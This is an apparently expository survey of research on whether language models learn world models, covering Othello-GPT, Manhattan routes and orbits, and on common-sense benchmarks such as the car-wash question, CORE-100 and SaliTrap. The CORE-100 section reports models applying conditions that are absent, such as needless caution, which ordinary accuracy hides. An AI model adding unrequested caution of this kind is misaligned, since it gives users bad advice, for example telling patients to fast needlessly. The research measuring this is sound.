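The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report that the models learned similar features of the board.

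Othello-GPT therefore adds to the evidence from belief states that next-token prediction can capture more than surface patterns. It is less clear whether the network learned a world model in the stronger sense. That depends on how it computes the board state and what else it can do with that state.

### A board computed from many local rules

A person would reconstruct the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT has too few layers to do this (eight, for games of up to 60 moves), so it has to use shortcuts.

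*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the representation towards "B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent". This is usually a good guess, because a disc at A4 often traps the discs beside it. But the move may have been legal because of a different line, in which case B4 and C4 haven't changed colour and other neurons have to correct the error.

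Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In the sixth of the eight layers, short rules about the board accounted for most of the activity of 913 out of 2,048 neurons. To test whether the rules mattered, they switched off the neurons that respond when a particular line of discs makes a move legal. When that line made the move legal, the move's probability fell by 6.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 points when a different line made it legal. These figures exclude squares near the centre, where the effect was weaker. The move usually remained among the network's predictions, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

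Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board representation becomes correct, so it doesn't always need the whole board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a cruder method may be enough. But changing the board representation at that stage still changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

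The representation may be more orderly than the rules that produce it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for a structure shared by the separate directions for each square, because squares and disc owners are distinct concepts.

A large enough set of local rules can give the right board almost every time, so "coherent model" and "set of rules" need not be opposites. The difference shows up in unusual positions, such as those that follow a pass. A player with no legal move must pass, and the list of moves doesn't mark this. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, the network predicts a legal move in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those that follow a pass. A short conventional program would make no errors in either group.

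Looking only at the network's top prediction also makes it seem more reliable than it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability it assigns to all illegal moves, which is the chance of an illegal move if software samples from its predictions. That total grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. They also tried to detect illegal moves from how far the network's activity shifts between one move and the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, their detector scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, or 75% after further processing of the activity. Guessing would give 50%, so the detector does better than chance but is far too weak for a safety monitor.

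### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Both probing and the share of legal moves can overstate how much of a world a network has learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

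They propose two stricter measures for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them:

- **Sequence compression.** If two sequences lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are valid after both. The measure is how often the model accepts the same continuations.
- **Sequence distinction.** If two sequences lead to different states, some continuation is valid after one and invalid after the other. Recall is the share of the shortest such continuations that the model also treats differently. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

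In practice, they count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

They applied these measures to taxi rides in Manhattan, whose streets they represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest when street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

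All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activity at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The models did worse on the stricter measures.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
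|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa said that closing 1% of the streets cuts accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. This is a loose description of the detour test. At each turn, the software had a 1% chance of overruling the model and taking a different legal turn, always one that left a way to reach the destination. No street was closed permanently. The shortest-route sequences average about 41 tokens, or roughly 38 turns, so about a third of the routes would have had at least one detour. About the same share failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to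 make a route fail.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by routes generated by the model trained on random walks, the best of the three. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Random mistakes on top of an accurate map therefore can't fully explain the model's errors.

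These failures don't contradict the theorem that competent agents must contain a world model. The theorem applies only to agents that are competent at a wide range of goals, and a navigator that fails after one detour lacks that competence.

The model trained with simulated traffic had 1.5 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the shortest-route model, and 14 times as much training data, but it did no better on compression and slightly worse after detours. The model trained on random walks did much better. Random walks include places and turns that no efficient route would. They also supplied more data, but less than three times as much as the traffic simulations.

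Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both measures and played almost perfect games after forced moves. The version trained on human championship games failed almost at once. Random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games cover more of the possible positions. Many records from high-stakes work are more like championship games. Hospital notes, for example, mostly describe what competent staff did and contain few examples of what follows an unusual mistake.

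Some of the taxi model's weakness came from too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* repeats the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. A model with ordinary next-token training then scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes were valid at a 75% detour rate. A model that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71, and 95% of its routes were valid. Multi-token prediction raised the share of valid routes just as much but didn't improve compression. None of the models recovered the true map.

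### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, moved from streets to planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which allowed good predictions of where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

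F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also applies to problems unrelated to planetary orbits. The researchers wanted to know whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn that law.

The training data consisted of 10 million simulated sequences, each recording the planets' positions at regular intervals in a solar system with up to ten planets. Dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins turned the positions into tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters then trained on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values.

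To find out what lay behind this accuracy, they developed the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network fills the gaps between a few examples. The test has four steps:

1. Specify the state that should matter. For an orbit, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
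4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs.

If the answers are only 0 or 1, two probabilities summarise the result:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Suppose a network is trained on sequences of moves along a line, where "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end one step from the start. If a copy of the network learns a new task and predicts 1 after one sequence and 0 after the other, it isn't using position to generalize. The test has to measure both whether predictions match when sequences end at the same position and whether they differ when the positions differ, because a network that always predicts 1 would pass the first check and fail the second.

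For orbits, where the answers are continuous, Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each and measured how closely predictions for different inputs were related. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

They then trained the network to predict forces. Even after it was given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger experiment, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to predictions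 from a simple method that had direct access to the true state.

The strange formulas don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are bad, the formula will be bad too. The firmer finding is that a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly could not learn to predict forces from examples that were sufficient for a learner with access to the state.

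On the inductive bias probe, a transformer trained on Othello games did no better than an untrained one. It scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while the untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both were then trained to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the one that had trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Training on games had therefore taught the network something useful about the board, even if it didn't use the exact board as its default basis for learning new tasks.

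Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on which moves were legal rather than on the full board. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, it often made mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict the next token, which is all its original training rewarded.

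### Three changes that produced Newtonian forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the orbit model's failure to specific design choices, starting with the 7,000 bins. Neighbouring bins represent almost the same place, but each starts training with an unrelated random vector, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the released model's vectors with a linear map, the R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents position this poorly can hardly calculate the distances it needs for the force.

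They studied the problem further on a simpler task, predicting points on a sine wave. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Keeping the map equally good while going from 64 bins to 1,024 therefore takes about 25 times as much data. Making the vectors longer stopped helping at about eight entries. When Liu and colleagues returned to 7,000 bins, improvement slowed sharply as they increased the data to 100 million tokens, but cutting the bins to 128 improved the map greatly.

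The simplest remedy is to drop the bins and let the network read and predict coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate when the network continues from its own predictions, so the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data tested.

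The improved network still predicted positions by fitting a curve to past ones and extending it, as Kepler might have done, rather than by using Newton's laws. When the network was given the previous 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9).

The last change was to let the network see only two positions. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

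next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Simple curve fitting can't recover the whole ellipse from only two positions, so the network has to compute the acceleration. With this restriction, a probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the R² for the measurements of the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

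This is good evidence that the network calculates something equivalent to the force, but it falls short of showing that the network discovered Newton's law. The equation above shows that the acceleration is almost a simple combination of the two positions the network receives and the one it predicts, so an accurate network could hardly avoid encoding it. The sun's pull was the same in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes rather than the inductive bias probe, so they have not shown that the new network would do better on the transfer tests the original failed.

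### Why the orbit results point to design

More training of the same kind would probably not have turned the original orbit model into a Newtonian one, because its predictions were already nearly perfect and there was very little loss left to drive further learning. Representing positions differently fixed its map of space, but using longer vectors didn't.

The network with a context of 100 positions predicted distant points on the orbit more accurately than the one with a context of two, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours Kepler's method over Newton's. A larger network would become better at fitting ellipses, and nothing in the loss would lead it to compute forces.

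This looks like a design limit by the definition used for other failures, since changing the representation and the context removed it even though the model was still trained to predict the next position. The evidence is incomplete because nobody has trained a much larger model on the original orbit data. More data did improve the map of space in the smaller experiments, so scale might close some of the gap, but this would take a lot of compute.

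The remedy also relied on knowing the law in advance. Liu and colleagues restricted the network to two positions because Newton's equations need no more. A developer who doesn't know the law can't choose the context this way, and a language model that saw only two words would be useless. However, Liu and colleagues suggest that the problem with bins could affect any model that divides continuous quantities into tokens, which would include some of the models that control robots and cars.

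### From small worlds to internet text

The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded from Othello-GPT that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the experiments support only the narrower claim that one network acquired a representation of the board and used it to predict moves. The failures also support only narrow claims. One transformer trained only on directions never learned the streets of Manhattan, but this doesn't show that a model trained on the internet lacks a usable map of Manhattan, because the internet also contains maps, addresses and descriptions of closed roads.

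Internet text states many laws outright, so a language model can learn Newton's law of gravitation from textbooks without deriving it from orbits. It is uncertain whether the model applies the law when nobody mentions it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a small test with three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. It was not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although a physicist might have tried 1/r² and found that it fitted. Five solar systems and one style of prompt are too few for a general conclusion, and newer models have since replaced all three.

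The earlier study by Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on general language models with puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. This shows that a broadly trained model can be inconsistent in the same way as the taxi model, at least in the case of one 2023 model on one type of puzzle.

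Researchers can't directly apply these measures to everyday life, because the measures require a complete list of states and rules to compare with the model, and no such list exists for a kitchen or a hospital ward. Probes have a related weakness, since they can detect only what their designers thought to look for. For a year, the evidence suggested that Othello-GPT had no linear representation of the board, until Nanda and colleagues tried different labels and found one.

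Most of the experiments also test a bare network that answers in one pass. A deployed model may have had post-training, and it may write out the state step by step, look up a map or run a simulation.

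## Tests of everyday common sense

Nobody can write down every state and rule of everyday life, so researchers test common sense with questions whose answers seem obvious to people. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, published in 2012, a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long," "it" is the ladder, but changing "long" to "small" makes "it" the van. Grammar alone can't give the answer, because both sentences have the same structure.

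By 2019, language models answered about 90% of the original questions correctly, and researchers had built larger multiple-choice tests. WinoGrande extends the pronoun questions, HellaSwag has models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Physical IQA covers how to use objects, and Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions. Models largely solved these too. GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag in 2023.

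### What the older benchmarks predict

A high score may not reflect common sense, because a model may have seen the questions during training or picked up accidental cues in the answer options. Some questions are also faulty. When researchers filtered about 10,000 HellaSwag questions for faults, they kept only about 1,500.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether models that do well on these tests also do well on other tasks that need the same kind of knowledge. They ranked 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on the four benchmarks, a revised version of each, and eight other tasks. These other tasks include a false-belief task, in which a model has to track where a character wrongly believes something is.

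The models' benchmark rankings matched their task rankings on only a few of the eight tasks. The match was best for false beliefs and for TRIP, which tests whether a model can tell if a sequence of physical events is possible. It was poor for most of the others, including indirect requests, such as mentioning the cold to get someone to close a window. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a benchmark and a task. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task had at most about one model in common.

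Some of the agreement probably reflects general ability. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for a model's size, its family and its scores on grammar, mathematics and science, no single correlation remained statistically significant, though 23 models are too few to rule out a real effect. However, the benchmarks helped predict results on false-belief tests and TRIP for model families left out of the calculation.

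Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them more informative. WinoGrande scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with false-belief scores (1 would mean identical rankings), but the figure was only 0.35 for a paraphrased version of WinoGrande. The eight tasks are small, one with only 31 questions, and the models are several generations old. So the study doesn't show how well benchmarks predict how a leading model performs in everyday use, but it gives a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of common sense in general.

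### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user posted a question that looks easier than most benchmark questions. The user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking.

Walking is the wrong answer because the car has to be at the car wash. The question doesn't mention this, and the only number it gives is a distance of 50 metres, which most people would walk for almost any other errand.

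In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times.

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

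The five models with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model, yet it did better than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right four times. This makes it doubtful that every correct answer came from working out where the car had to be.

Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash, Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer for the wrong reason on its first attempt. It chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten runs, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, but still recommended walking.

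Wunderlich also had Rapidata, a data company, ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% said to drive. GPT-5 was right in seven out of ten runs, so Wunderlich concludes that it is about as reliable as the average human.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The 71.5% is the share of people who got the question right once, whereas GPT-5's 70% measures how consistently one system answers. Someone who realises that the car has to be there will presumably say "drive" every time. The participants also chose between two buttons and, as Wunderlich admits, had no time to think, while the models had to write down a reason. If 43% of the participants understood the question and the other 57% pressed a button at random, the result would be 71.5%. The survey does count against the article's claim that any human instinctively knows the answer.

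A single famous question is a poor measure of common sense, because developers can train their models on it.

### How distance competes with the unstated condition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how the answer depends on distance. They gave seven open models the car-wash question at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where either answer can be right. They didn't let the models write anything first. Instead they read off the probabilities of the two answers and calculated

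score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. If the answer depended only on the car having to be present, the car-wash score would be negative and the same at every distance.

In all seven models, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The unstated condition lowered the whole curve by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points, depending on the model, but distance still affected the answer.

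| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | First tested distance that favours driving for coffee | First tested distance that favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | none up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B, the odds in favour of walking 10 metres are about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 130 to 1 for a car wash. Changing the destination to a car wash lowers the odds greatly, but the model still favours walking. GPT-OSS-120B gets the car-wash question right at every distance because its preference for walking is so weak, even for coffee, that a modest shift reverses it. In an ordinary test, its correct answers would look like successful reasoning about the car.

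These scores come from answers given without written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, so its immediate answer is probably a bad guide to the advice it would give after reasoning in writing.

To find out how common such errors are, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 142 everyday questions, each with an obvious cue that points to the wrong answer and an unstated condition that overrules it. The conditions fall into five groups:

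- **Presence:** something has to be at the destination, like the car.
- **Capability:** the proposed means can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot.
- **Validity:** the plan violates a precondition, such as driving on a flat tyre.
- **Scope:** the business doesn't offer the service.
- **Procedure:** a required step or opening time rules the plan out.

Fourteen models answered 84.2% of the questions correctly on average. They averaged 61.5% on questions about presence and between 81.7% and 93.3% on every other group. On 19 scenarios written in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 84% with a weak one.

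### Why ordinary accuracy flatters models

A model might recommend driving to the car wash because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish the two. Walking is then the sensible answer, and a model that favours driving will get it wrong.

CORE-100, also by Li, Zhang and colleagues, applies this idea to 100 scenarios. Each scenario, like a Winograd schema, comes in two versions that differ by a small edit. One pair, for example, replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. At least four of five raters had to agree on the better action in each version, and the edit had to reverse their preference. Two other people checked that the edit changed nothing else important. Of 141 candidate scenarios, 41 were excluded, including the car-wash scenario, which failed validation even after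 a rewrite.

The main measure is selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is the probability that a model chooses the action the condition calls for when the condition applies, and p_R is the probability that it chooses the same action after the edit removes the condition. A model that always responds correctly to the condition has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so its selectivity is 1. A model that always chooses the cautious action has a selectivity of 0 because both probabilities are 1, but it would get full marks on a test that used only the original questions.

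GPT-5.4, for example, chose the required action in 91.6% of its answers when the condition applied and in 30.6% when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.61. The ten models tested had selectivities from 0.41 to 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the human raters.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
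| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figure is somewhat too high because it comes from the same ratings that were used to remove scenarios on which people disagreed.

Average accuracy over the two versions is (1 + S)/2, which gives 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Ordinary accuracy is just p_A, or 91.6%, so it flatters the model by 11.1 percentage points. In general, the difference is

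p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½ · (p_R − (1 − p_A))

The right-hand side is half the difference between how often a model applies a condition that isn't there and how often it misses one that is. All ten models made the first kind of error more often, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well they did. Ordinary accuracy also ranked them differently from selectivity. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition and would come first on an ordinary test, but it came fourth for selectivity because it applied conditions that weren't there in 18% of cases.

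Needless caution matters less than a missed condition when someone is deciding whether to walk or drive. But an assistant also gives bad advice if it tells patients to fast before blood tests that don't require it, and a test can't detect this mistake if every question has a hidden condition.

The ten models were still weakest on presence in CORE-100. When a condition applied, they chose correctly in 73% of presence scenarios and in 92% to nearly 100% of scenarios in the other groups. On the 16 presence scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right in 96% of their answers, and GPT-5.4 was right in 47%. These results are more mixed than Li, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. Training on the viral question may have helped, but few of these scenarios are about washing cars.

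### Impossible tasks with plenty of numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, SaliTrap, built from 1,145 requests that can't be carried out. In one, the user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand 120 metres in a funnel that has to stay open at the bottom. The request gives the size of the funnel, the worker's pace and the price per trip, then asks for the number of trips and the total cost. A good answer points out that the sand would run out of the funnel.

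Other requests involve using a tool where it can't work, studying now to improve a past exam result, or paying at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies the problem and doesn't go on to plan the task.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of items. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, eight models scored below 30%, and the lowest score was 8.8%. Models failed more often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers.

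Wu and colleagues selected the items because they made models fail, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They tried candidate requests on four strong models and kept those that produced a wrong answer. If a model detected the trap, software rewrote the request to hide it better. The four models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also among the 12 in the final test, so the selection affected their scores.

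Some failures are also less serious than others. In 13.5% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the problem early but still supplied the requested plan. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 44.0% of its answers. A user who read such an answer carefully would learn that the plan can't work.

Wu and colleagues say that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap. That figure excludes the cases in which it recognised the trap and avoided it. Including them lowers the rate to about 56%, which is still high.

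Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models had the knowledge they failed to act on. They took cases where four models had mentioned the trap but complied anyway, and retried them in three ways. When they added a hint that the task might be impossible, the models answered 60% to 99% of these cases correctly. When they told the models that the question contained a trap, the models got 90% to 99% right. When they removed the task and asked only about the underlying fact, such as whether an open funnel can hold sand, the models got 90% to 97% right.

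So the model often showed the relevant knowledge once the misleading task was removed. However, Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only on answers in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so its knowledge was hardly in doubt. Knowledge is most likely to be missing in the answers that never mentioned the problem, which they didn't test this way.

### Whether better prompts repair the failure

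If models have the knowledge, a suitable instruction might get them to use it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the car-wash question with a distance of 100 metres. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

| Instructions before the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 30% |
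| Adviser, plus describe the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| All of these | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

Telling the model that the car was in the driveway helped less than making it state the task. In all 17 correct answers under the four-step instruction, the model described the task as something to be done with the car. In the three wrong answers, it focused on the person. Once the model has written "get your car to the car wash", "drive" is a much more likely conclusion.

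The effect can disappear in a longer prompt, as Jo found in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). With the four steps in a short prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 runs. When the same steps were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, it recommended driving in 0% or 30% of runs, depending on the user profile. Jo blames instructions that encourage the model to answer first and explain afterwards. In one run, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps and told the user to drive.

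This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, which could have affected the result. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so its perfect score may be due more to the new model than to the instruction.

Telling models to first check whether the task was physically possible also improved results on SaliTrap. GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%.

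None of these experiments included questions where the extra caution would be wrong. A prompt that made a model recommend driving everywhere would score 100% on Jo's question. On SaliTrap, a model could get a high score by finding something impossible in every request, including sensible ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used CORE-100 to test three common kinds of instruction on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, with DeepSeek R1 gaining 0.04 when told to break the goal into steps.

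Listing the conditions raised GPT-5.4's score on the earlier set of 500 prompts by nine percentage points but lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04. A fourth instruction asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied absent conditions 31 percentage points more often and became no better at finding real ones.

These results don't refute Jo's. The four models already chose correctly in 87% to 100% of cases when a condition applied, so a prompt could improve little there, whereas Sonnet 4.5 started from zero. Jo's prompt also differed from all of theirs. A fair comparison would ask Sonnet 4.5 the gift-card question with the four steps in its prompt. Until somebody does this, Jo's experiments show how to get the right answer about the car wash, but not how to make a model better at judging when a condition applies.

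Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found much greater harm from prompting in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. In that study, such instructions cut accuracy on questions without the condition by 40 percentage points or more on average, and turning on extended reasoning had a similar effect. All three researchers also worked on CORE-100, where the harm was mostly close to zero.

A difference in grading could explain some of this. When the CORE-100 researchers had GPT-5.4 grade answers and told it about the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on versions where the condition no longer applied. It made no errors without that information. The small effects on CORE-100 are the more trustworthy of the two because they come from choices between A and B that a simple program can read.

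### Alice's brother and his sisters

Another way to test for a general skill is to change details that shouldn't matter. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this with a puzzle they call the "Alice in Wonderland" problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has two brothers and four sisters, the answer is five, because Alice is also his sister.

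The researchers posed the question with four different pairs of small numbers, testing each combination of model, numbers and prompt at least 30 times. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models of that generation scored below 40%. Accuracy also varied widely between pairs. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another, although the reasoning is identical.

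Models that failed the original problem could still answer simpler questions about the same family, including how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original problem and also requires counting Alice. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and recognise that Alice is a girl, but they did not reliably combine these steps when the question was from the brother's point of view.

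The original puzzle became less useful as a test soon after it was published in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved it almost perfectly but did badly on a new version that featured both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had entered the training data. To test whether this could explain the pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the puzzle. Its score on the original rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still failed the new version. Leaked questions can therefore produce this pattern, but the experiment does not show that they did so for Claude.

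Reasoning models did better on a version about friends instead of siblings, but most remained uneven. DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time, though it scored 97% on a well-known set of much harder mathematics problems. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94% on those problems but 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across three versions, and their accuracy varied much less when the numbers in the question changed.

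All these models are old, and a current one may well solve every version. But the experiment still shows that a model can do very well on hard problems while its success on an easy one depends on the numbers in it.

### Missing knowledge or knowledge not applied

On most of these text questions, the models seem to have had the facts they needed. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no special instructions, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. The question gives the answer away, but a model that didn't know how a car wash works could hardly use the hint.

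CORE-100 is a better-controlled version of this test. Adding a clause that stated the condition, but not the answer, raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 87% to 98% and Llama 4 Scout's from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. Models can therefore usually act on a condition once somebody states it.

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested whether two open models internally represented the condition even when the prompt didn't state it. A simple probe of the models' internal activity could tell whether a prompt contained a hidden condition, with an accuracy of 94.5% for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied activity from a prompt that stated the condition into one that didn't. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

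They conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it in their decisions. The evidence is suggestive at best. The probe only had to tell two versions of a prompt apart, so it may have relied on differences in wording. The successful transfer used activity from a prompt that already stated the condition. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe could find the information, but nobody has shown that the model uses it.

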